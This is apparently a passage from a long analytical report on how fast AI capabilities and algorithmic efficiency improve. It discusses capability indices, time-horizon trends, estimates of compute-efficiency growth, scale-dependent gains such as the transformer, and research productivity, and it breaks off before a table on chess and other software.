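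One high score is weak evidence of a second acceleration, especially since rankings depend on the subject. Astra scored 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch has also changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version with better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

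The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looked at individual companies' trends and found that OpenAI accounted for almost all of the acceleration in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. Anthropic then overtook OpenAI, much as OpenAI had earlier overtaken its competitors.

On this reading, the recent acceleration may be a one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that reached Anthropic a year late, and the overall frontier has not sped up twice. The other common explanation is that AI systems are now speeding up AI research. METR also examined Anthropic's internal capability index and estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A doubling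 is compatible with either explanation.

### Sudden jumps and real work

Individual benchmarks can suggest much more dramatic changes, even when the underlying ability rises steadily. Suppose that scores follow the formula behind the ECI, the first model scores 1%, and each new model's capability rises by enough to add one unit to a(C − D). The next models would score about 3%, 7%, 17%, 36%, 60%, 80%, 92% and 97%. Progress would seem to be absent at first, then surge, then stall, although capability rose by the same amount each time.

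Researchers also tend to design new benchmarks around what current models can't do, so most new benchmarks start near the bottom of this curve. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and leading models scored under 1%. A steep rise from such a low start would not by itself be evidence that progress has sped up.

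High benchmark scores also don't guarantee good performance at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

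Some of that gap is unsurprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas real work usually depends on prior context. METR warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid labour. If the gap stayed constant, the trend could still be a good guide to the speed of progress, just as a constant error in human times leaves the doubling time unchanged. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, but this is a more serious objection than the size of the gap, because it concerns the rate of progress.

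### What "steady" can mean

Judging whether AI progress is steady requires comparing the sizes of earlier and later improvements. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI allows this. Unlike a degree Celsius, a benchmark point does not represent the same amount everywhere on its scale. According to *General capability*, benchmark data can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. For a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, even a very low success rate would be transformative, and raising it further might matter much less.

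Whether progress appears to slow, hold steady or speed up depends partly on the scale used to measure it, as with the error rate that halves every year. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the rate of doubling is steady, but each doubling adds more hours than the last. A steady trend on the ECI means the same number of points gained each year, but Epoch could have chosen a scale on which the yearly gains grew or shrank.

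Doubling the time horizon is harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, allowing the relation between human time and difficulty to be nonlinear. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but they see no reason to assume that the relation will stay regular for tasks longer than those METR has tested.

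According to Todd, many people reason that an AI with the general planning and error-correction skills for multi-week tasks should be able to do multi-month ones too. A model that could finish a task of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches, so on this view the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially even if the underlying skills improve steadily. A reader of Todd's article objected that junior programmers who learn to complete multi-week tasks don't automatically learn to lead projects that take years. METR's data don't yet extend far enough to settle this.

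The date on which a model first passes a given test doesn't depend on the scale used to measure progress, so forecasts of such dates are a fair check on whether progress is faster or slower than people expected. The forecasts for Opus 4.6 and for Astra without written reasoning both underestimated progress, but the hope for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was too optimistic.

If the apparent acceleration of 2024 came only from a stretched part of the ECI scale, where the same improvement adds more points, every company's models should have seemed to speed up on reaching those scores. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old rate for about another year, by which time they had probably passed the scores at which OpenAI's sped up. So OpenAI probably did begin improving its models faster in 2024, although nobody can say how much faster in units that mean the same thing across the whole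 scale.

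## How fast do AI algorithms improve, and how sure is the figure?

Most recent estimates put algorithmic efficiency growth at between 3× and 10× a year, so each year developers need a third to a tenth as much training compute to reach the same capability. The true figure could easily be lower or higher. Experiments with small models give only about 1.6× a year, and some researchers think most of the improvement comes from better training data or larger training runs rather than new algorithms. If they are right about larger runs, a slowdown in spending on chips would slow algorithmic progress too.

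### Two ways to measure efficiency

The most direct method is to choose a score and measure how much compute older and newer systems need to reach it. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition by reimplementing popular open-source models and measuring how much training each needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports their result as a 44-fold fall in compute. Over the seven years to 2019, that is about 1.7× a year, or a halving every 15 months. On an English-to-French translation test, Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 model needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 model, which is almost 4× a year.

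The estimated rate of progress can vary greatly with the score chosen as the target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy in image recognition halved every 7.7 months, but that for 88% it halved every three weeks. The faster rate would mean a 250,000-fold improvement in a year. Only a few recent models had reached 88%, so that estimate probably reflects mostly chance differences between them.

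Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a similar example for language models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

The alternative is to fit an equation to many published results without rerunning the models. Ho and colleagues did this with 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using an extended version of the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. Let N be the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), D the amount of training text and T the number of years since a reference date. The prediction error L is then roughly

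L = (c/N^p) e^(−aT) + (d/D^q) e^(−bT),

where the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. The exponential factors give each passing year the same effect as a larger model and more text. For fixed N and D, the effective size of the model grows at a rate of a/p a year and the effective amount of data at b/q. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate

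g = a/p + b/q,

and the required compute halves every (ln 2)/g years.

This method measures progress as whatever model size and the amount of data don't explain. A better architecture raises a or b, but so do cleaner text and a more favourable way of running the test. Economists have the same problem measuring productivity, which they usually calculate as the growth that capital and labour don't explain.

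Ho and colleagues found that the required compute halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a gain of 2.7× a year, with a range from 1.8× to 6.3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on this study for its figure of 2× to 6×. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while physical training compute grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues warned that no two models in their data showed a gain anywhere near that large.

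### Estimates for the whole development process

The 2024 study covers only pretraining. Later estimates use benchmark scores, which also reflect some of the reinforcement learning and other work that comes afterwards. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the ECI, models capability as

k ln C + b,

where C is training compute. Its authors estimated k from families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. They then treated any rise in b over time as algorithmic progress. A rise of Δb in a year is worth a factor of e^(Δb/k) in compute, so the result is very sensitive to k. Suppose that capability at fixed compute rises by 0.3 units a year. If ten times as much compute also adds 0.3 units, efficiency is growing tenfold a year. If it adds 0.6 units, efficiency is growing only about 3.2-fold. The three model families in the study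 gave rates from 1× to 50×.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, fitted a model of METR's time horizon. Cunningham and colleagues give their rate of algorithmic progress as 3.5× a year, while Ho's essay lists it as 3×. Ho's own best guess is 10× a year for all training, though he says his guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Growth per year | Range |
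|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | None given |
| Ho and colleagues | Language model pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3–3.5× | 2–40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Developers with the best algorithms | 9× | 3–40× |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 2–50× |

The estimates differ partly because they include different things. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models improved by about as much as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute, and a study of pretraining alone leaves out this gain. Estimates for the developers with the best algorithms will also tend to be higher than estimates for the whole field. Outsiders can't fully resolve these differences because developers have published little about how much compute they use after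 pretraining.

A more basic weakness of the statistical method is that it treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. Parker Whitfill works out the consequences in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). The estimated rate is the yearly improvement at a fixed scale divided by the benefit of greater scale. If developers with weaker methods tend to use more data, data will look less useful than it is and the estimate will be too high, whereas it will be too low if the better developers use more data.

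Experiments that vary the data and keep the algorithm fixed avoid this problem. Whitfill compared the statistical results with such experiments and tentatively estimated that the usual method overstates progress by a factor of about nine. If that factor applied to the whole rate, a halving time of eight months would become about six years. Ho, whose own study is being criticized, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

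Ho still thinks that a severalfold improvement each year is likely, partly because individual comparisons support it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho derives a rate of 2× to 5× a year from such comparisons. This is reasonable evidence against a halving time of six years, at least for the abilities that such exams measure.

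### The GPT-2 record

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, comes closer to a controlled test. Contestants train a model about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, using the same text and the same eight chips. Whoever reaches a fixed prediction error fastest holds the record. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

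This works out at more than 6× a year, which overstates the pace of research because contestants began with an old design and spent the first months adding already published techniques. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to these imports, 3.0 to adaptations of existing ideas, and only 1.6 to ideas that originated in the competition. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, MIT researcher Hans Gundlach instead spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6× a year with the data and model size held fixed. Better data and better use of it would raise the total from about 30× to 300×, or 2.2× a year.

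Larger figures for GPT-2 usually include more than algorithmic progress. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026. That is a 600-fold reduction, or about 2.5× a year. But Gundlach estimates that hardware became roughly 11 times cheaper per calculation between 2019 and 2024, and removing that leaves about 1.8× a year.

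Cunningham and colleagues mention a 700-fold fall in training time over the same seven years. METR traces a figure of 707 to Whitfill, who held the hardware fixed but included methods that make the same chips work faster. According to METR, Whitfill and Gundlach agree that the number of calculations fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or roughly 30-fold in seven years. On Whitfill's figures, the remaining factor of about 20 came from doing the calculations faster, for example by using less precise numbers. Gundlach estimates this contribution at only about 2.25× up to 2024 and 1.1× since, but the prices behind that estimate are uncertain enough to change it considerably.

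### Adding up the innovations

If algorithms really became 22,000 times as efficient, it should be possible to list the innovations responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do so in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error.

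Every component they tested gave less than a twofold gain. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving a normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range, from after each layer to before it. A modern optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, gave 1.67×, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×. The schedule that sets the size of the adjustments made less than a 5% difference.

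The gains also overlapped. The researchers compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design before transformers, which reads text one word at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total gain of 21.7×, but the actual gain was 7.9×. They suggest an analogy with cars, in which a Model T engine may run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so replacing parts one at a time exaggerates what each new part contributed.

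Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other studies. They allowed 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into units. This brought the total to about 76×, which left a factor of 290 unaccounted for.

### Gains that grow with scale

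Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the missing factor to the size of their experiments. A scale-dependent algorithm is one whose benefit is small in small training runs and grows with training compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency in a run of 10¹⁵ calculations. In a run of 10²⁵, the method would still double efficiency if it is scale-independent, but might multiply it by 1,000 if it is scale-dependent.

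The transformer seems to be an improvement of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and subtracted the part of the error that no model could remove. The remaining error fell as C^(−0.093) for transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is again training compute. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to

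C^(0.093/0.067) ≈ C^1.39.

The transformer's advantage grows with compute (C) as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase. It was 7.9× at a fairly high error level and 29× at a lower one. The trend implies an advantage of about 77× at the scale of 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer.

Another scale-dependent improvement came from correcting the balance between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers spend most additional compute on larger models. With 100 times as much compute, their formula calls for a model about 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and text should grow about equally, which in this example means roughly tenfold each. Following the earlier formula wastes little compute in small runs but much more in large ones.

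Extrapolating to a training run of 2023, with about 10²² calculations, gives the following gains over an LSTM.

| Source of improvement | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352× | 8.5 |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 1.9 |
| Scale-independent innovations | 2.6× | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360× | 11.7 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the doublings. The reconstructed total corresponds to 2.1× a year between 2012 and 2023 and is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold headline figure. The real gap is somewhat wider, because Ho and colleagues' figure covers only the nine years from 2014. Better data might explain some of the gap, as might many small innovations that Gundlach and colleagues did not test.

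Progress was much slower for anyone with little compute. In a training run of 10¹⁶ calculations, the same innovations yield only about a 20-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 1.3× a year, which is less than the 32-fold improvement expected from Moore's law over ten years. For runs of 10¹⁸ calculations, Gundlach gives a 155-fold gain over the same period, or about 1.6× a year.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation, since the 2023 training run was at least ten thousand times as large as any in the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ calculations, the total gain ranged from 485× to almost 36,000×. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every version. Some of the transformer's advantage may also come from better tuning, because researchers have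 spent years learning to train large transformers well and have never made the same effort for LSTMs.

Forethought argues that the study may, if anything, understate the role of scale, because Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain. Two other studies estimated gains of 7× at 10²² calculations and 20× at 10²⁰. These estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain increased with compute.

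Scale-dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Suppose developers train mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute each year but discover nothing new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that algorithmic efficiency would still grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because larger runs benefit more from the transformer. It would stay at 2× relative to ordinary transformers. Algorithmic efficiency can therefore follow a smooth exponential trend even without new ideas.

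### Is the progress really in the data?

Another explanation is that developers have mainly improved their training data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2, yet performs vastly better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's data, which is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks that people test models on. Meta trained Llama 2 on mostly unsorted web pages, while Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge admits that he is arguing from experience in the field, not detailed evidence, and proposes settling the matter by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

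In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author compared the gains from newer data with those from newer training recipes. They chose one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

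This supports Millidge, but the gains again overlap. Multiplied together, they would come to 44×. Changing both the recipe and the data from 2019 to 2025 versions brought only about 15× in six years, or 1.57× a year. Patel and his co-author also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They think better recipes mainly helped by making very large training runs possible, which a test on small models can't show. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a similar case, in which a 2019 method reduced memory use enough to make long inputs practical, although it made the model slightly worse at a given input length.

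Gundlach replies that developers have learned to use data better, which is different from having better data. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on one test with about a tenth as much training, using newer text that he did not have to repeat. OpenAI might have saved much of the extra compute in 2019 by collecting more of the same kind of text. Gundlach guesses that higher quality alone was worth 2× to 4×. He finds Millidge's view more convincing for specialised tests, such as difficult mathematics.

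The choice of measure probably explains part of this disagreement. The 22,000-fold figure is based on how well models predict ordinary text. Training on a large supply of exam questions may do little to improve that, but it can greatly raise benchmark scores, which the later estimates use. If a model improves mainly on what its developers chose to teach, those estimates will overstate its progress on everything else.

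Some gains from data also don't help developers at the frontier. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its larger predecessor, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so this looks like a gain of more than 30×. Distillation lets developers reproduce existing abilities with less compute, but they can't use it in the same way to build a model better than the best one available.

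Ho concludes that better data and scale-dependence both matter, but that neither clearly explains the whole rate. Capabilities kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to attribute to scale. Better data may not explain everything either, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

### A few large ideas or many small ones

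Ho and colleagues (2024) credit the transformer with about 20% of the doublings in efficiency, while Gundlach and colleagues (2025) credit it with 72%. In Ho and colleagues' statistical model, the transformer has a roughly constant advantage, of 7.2× in the largest runs, so they attribute most later gains to the passage of time. Gundlach and colleagues let the advantage grow with compute and need far fewer other innovations to explain the same history.

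METR classified the speedrun's records by originality and found that shallow and moderate ones accounted for about 21× of the 31× speedup. But the competition keeps the model small, so it is a poor test of ideas whose benefits depend on scale, and Gundlach found no clear example of such an idea among the records. Most likely, many small ideas slowly improve efficiency at any given scale, while a few large ones produce most of the gain when training runs grow.

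Small ideas can keep improving algorithms even if compute stops growing, as long as researchers keep finding them. The small-scale estimates of roughly 1.6× a year are the better guide to progress in that case, though they may include some catching up and some tricks that fail in larger models. Gains from scale-dependent ideas already in use would stop growing if training runs stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues account for this dependence by assuming that spending on compute drives algorithmic progress. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, they expect models to reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than they would if the simple trend continued.

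Gains from data may also be limited. Most of the collections that Patel and his co-author tested come from the same archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed archive can improve the data only so much. Synthetic text and expert-written tasks could extend the supply, but the experiment did not test either.

Long-range forecasts of algorithmic efficiency depend mostly on the assumed rate of improvement, which is very uncertain. Over five years, efficiency grows 32-fold at 2× a year, the bottom of Ho's 80% interval. It grows 100,000-fold at his best guess of 10× a year, and more than 300-million-fold at 50×, the top of the interval.

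Forethought adds that past rates could overstate or understate future progress because algorithmic gains depend on scale. If large training runs produced most of the historical gains, progress with a fixed amount of compute should be slower than the headline rates, and any feedback loop that relied on software alone would be weaker. But much larger runs could reveal methods that are useless at today's scale, and nobody can estimate how many such methods exist from those already found.

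## How much more research does each gain take?

In nearly every field that economists have measured, each further gain takes more research than the last, and the same is probably true of AI. But the size of the increase varies enormously. Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took only about 15% more research than the last, whereas each doubling of US productivity takes roughly nine times as much. For AI software, a reasonable first estimate is twice as much, but the data are so poor that the true figure could be very different.

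### Chips, crops and the US economy

The best-known evidence comes from four economists, among them Charles Jones, who measured how much growth each researcher produces. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as

(growth rate of A) / S,

where A measures results, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and S is the effective number of researchers. They calculate S by dividing research spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers, so that a pay rise does not count as extra research. Many growth models assume that research productivity stays constant, in which case a fixed number of researchers could sustain the same percentage growth forever. Bloom and colleagues found it falling almost everywhere they looked.

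Computer chips are the clearest case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" For nearly half a century, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. This growth of about 35% a year stayed steady, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years, and the industry kept Moore's law going by hiring enough researchers to compensate.

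The Jones law gives a rough estimate of what those extra researchers achieved. If chipmakers had kept their research at its 1971 level, the number of transistors on a chip would still have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014, assuming that λ is 1 and β is 0.2, the value that fits chip density. But by then the number would have been doubling only every eight years. Doubling every two years throughout gives a rise of about three million-fold.

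Other fields show the same pattern. Yields of the main US crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research effort behind them rose 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk essay that disputes the study's conclusion, summarises these figures from the study. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for seed yields, and at a similar rate for medical research that reduced deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the stock-market-listed companies sampled, by an average of about 10% a year, though Bloom and colleagues consider these data less reliable.

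Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity now grows somewhat more slowly than it did then. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year.

This last figure bears on Kurzweil's argument that a new method takes over whenever an old one nears its limits. Research on steam engines, and later on electric motors and semiconductors, could run into diminishing returns in each field while constant effort still produced a constant overall rate of progress. Research productivity would then fall within each field but not across the economy. It has fallen across the economy too, so new fields have not appeared fast enough to offset the diminishing returns in old ones.

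### Why later gains cost more

The simplest explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first. Another is the burden of knowledge, the economist Benjamin Jones's argument that people have to learn more before they can add anything new. In 2009 he showed that inventors had become older by the time of their first patent and that research teams had grown. A scientist who trains until 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of a research career, even if ideas at the frontier are as plentiful as ever.

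Expanding research rapidly can also make it less productive. Many researchers working at once duplicate one another's work, which λ represents in the Jones law. The average researcher may also become less able as a field recruits more widely. The economists Ekerdt and Wu found that this decline in average ability can explain falling research productivity, and that such declines in productivity are temporary.

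It matters which of these causes is strongest. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites two reviews of earlier estimates. One found that accumulated ideas make further progress only slightly harder, while the other found fairly steep diminishing returns to adding research effort at any one time. If duplication is the main problem, rushing research makes it much less productive. With λ at 1/2, for example, a company that puts ten years' worth of research effort into one year makes only about as much progress as it normally would in 3.2 years.

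### Are ideas or growth harder to find?

Critics of the study have questioned both its definition of an idea and its data. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, point out that the result depends on defining ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. Suppose plant breeders add two bushels an acre to a crop's yield every year. That is 2% growth when the yield is 100 bushels, but only 1% when it reaches 200. By this definition, research productivity has halved, although the breeders still add the same two bushels each year. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

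For AI, the percentage definition is the more useful one, because the growth of effective compute depends on the factor by which efficiency rises.

A more direct challenge came in 2025, when a group of economists counted patents instead of inferring ideas from growth. The latest version of their paper, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), follows all US private companies with employees from 1977 to 2021 and finds that patents per dollar of research spending rose. A company that increased its research spending by 10% obtained about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more by 2016.

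Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, to check whether companies had simply started to patent more trivial ideas. According to Asterisk, companies now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. The link between a company's patents and its productivity growth also stayed fairly steady. Patents per research dollar did fall among listed companies, but their share of all patents shrank from 63% to 55%.

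If ideas are still plentiful, something else must be slowing growth. Asterisk attributes the slowdown to markets that reward innovative companies less than they used to, so productive companies now take less business from unproductive ones. In agriculture, for example, breeders could produce better seeds every year, but yields would still grow slowly if farmers hesitated to buy them.

This is a serious alternative explanation for the whole economy, but a weaker one for chips. Transistor counts are an engineering result, so slow adoption by customers does little to explain why each doubling needs more engineers. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that patents are only some of the ideas that matter. Their estimates do not establish cause and effect.

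The two studies may conflict less than their titles suggest. Fort and colleagues relate a company's growth to the percentage growth of its patent stock. On that measure, a company with 1,000 patents needs ten times as many new patents to grow as fast as a company with 100. Each percentage point of growth therefore costs more as the stock gets larger, even if every research dollar produces as many patents as before.

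Erdil and colleagues found a different weakness when they reanalysed the US data. Research effort and productivity both rose smoothly for decades, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data contain about as much information for separating the effects of λ and β as three independent years would. They could not even rule out, at the usual standard of significance, that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. The widely held belief that research drives growth therefore has to rest on other evidence. Other critics have argued that the result for chips changes considerably depending on which research is counted.

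### What AI companies put into research

AI companies have expanded their research much faster than chipmakers did. According to public estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. A staff that triples every year grows 18-fold in under three years, whereas the chip industry took more than four decades to expand its research that much. Tripling every year would also turn a staff of 1,000 into 59 million within ten years, so this growth cannot last long unless AI systems do the extra work.

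Most of the computing power that AI companies use for research and development goes to experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, which here include all training that did not directly shape a released model. Later studies found similar proportions at Chinese companies and in the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models. Training a finished model therefore takes much less compute than discovering how to train it.

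Researchers' salaries are another large expense, which a 2024 estimate put at around a third of the cost of developing a model. The compute that runs AI systems doing research was probably the smallest input until recently, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. No company has published enough to show how its total research spending is split between these inputs or how that split has changed.

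Combining the inputs into one figure for research effort requires weights. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget so as to get the most research for its money, the right weight for each input is its share of spending:

g_R = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + s₃g₃.

Here g_R is the growth rate of research effort, and s and g are each input's spending share and growth rate. The inputs are staff, experiment compute and compute for AI researchers. The growth rates are continuous, so a quantity that triples in a year grows at ln 3, or about 1.10.

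Suppose salaries make up a third of spending and staff grows 2.5-fold a year, while compute makes up the rest and grows 3.3-fold. Research effort then grows at (1/3) ln 2.5 + (2/3) ln 3.3 ≈ 1.10, so it triples every year. This is only an illustration, because the salary share comes from the cost of developing individual models, and the compute growth figure includes chips used to serve customers.

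An alternative is to subtract the rise in prices from the growth of total research spending. That needs a price index for AI research, which nobody has. An ordinary index would not work, because the price of computing falls quickly while wages do not.

### The return to research

The return to research, r, is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency twice, a fourfold gain.

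Under the Jones law, efficiency in steady growth rises at λ/β times the rate of research effort. The return to research is therefore the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, divided by that of effort:

r = λ/β = g_A/g_R.

Current effort can substitute for cumulative effort because, after effort has grown exponentially for a long time, both grow at the same rate.

If one doubling of cumulative research effort brings r doublings of efficiency, doubling efficiency once requires multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. For chips, density grew 35% a year while research effort grew 6.8%, which gives an r of about 5, so each doubling takes about 1.15 times as much research as the last. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues' central estimate implies an r of about 0.32, so each doubling takes almost nine times as much.

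For AI, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. The calculation is then

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1,

and each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. If effort stopped growing, progress would slow quickly. With r and λ both equal to 1, five years of constant effort would multiply efficiency by about 6.5, while five more years of tripling would multiply it by 243.

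The result is sensitive to both assumptions. Estimates of efficiency growth range from about 1.6-fold a year in experiments with small models to 10-fold a year in Ho's best guess for all training. The table shows r for three rates of efficiency growth and three rates of effort growth.

| Efficiency grows each year | Effort doubles | Effort triples | Effort quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
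| 3-fold | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 10-fold | 3.32 | 2.10 | 1.66 |

At the extremes, each doubling takes less than a quarter more research than the last or almost eight times as much. The answer of 1 also combines figures from different periods. The threefold growth in efficiency comes mainly from models released between 2012 and 2023, while the staff figures begin in 2022. Companies also improve their models partly by using methods that outsiders published, so it is hard to decide whether to count all AI researchers or only those at the leading companies. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow counts often grow much faster in a new field because they start from a lower base.

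### Chess engines and other software

Chess programs offer the best data on how research improves software. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a free chess engine whose volunteer developers test every proposed change by having versions of the program play each other. The researchers converted gains in playing strength into equivalent reductions in the computing needed, which gave them 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests the developers completed each day.

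The estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so each doubling of efficiency took about 2.3 times as much research as the last. Statistical tests supported a link between developers' testing and progress, but could not rule out an r above 1. It is also uncertain whether more testing causes more progress, since developers may run more tests when they see promising ideas.

Dividing Stockfish's 55% annual efficiency growth by the 23% annual growth in tests would have given a very different answer, 2.4. That shortcut is reliable only when growth is steady. On the researchers' estimate, 23% more tests a year could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%, so Stockfish was apparently still benefiting from an early period of fast progress. The estimate of 1 for AI comes from the same shortcut, so it could be wrong by a similar factor.

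For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people who had published papers on each. They used these data to narrow a very broad starting assumption about r, with a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5. The table gives their estimates for all five fields. The interval for chess follows from its standard error, and the last column shows how much research each doubling takes compared with the one before.

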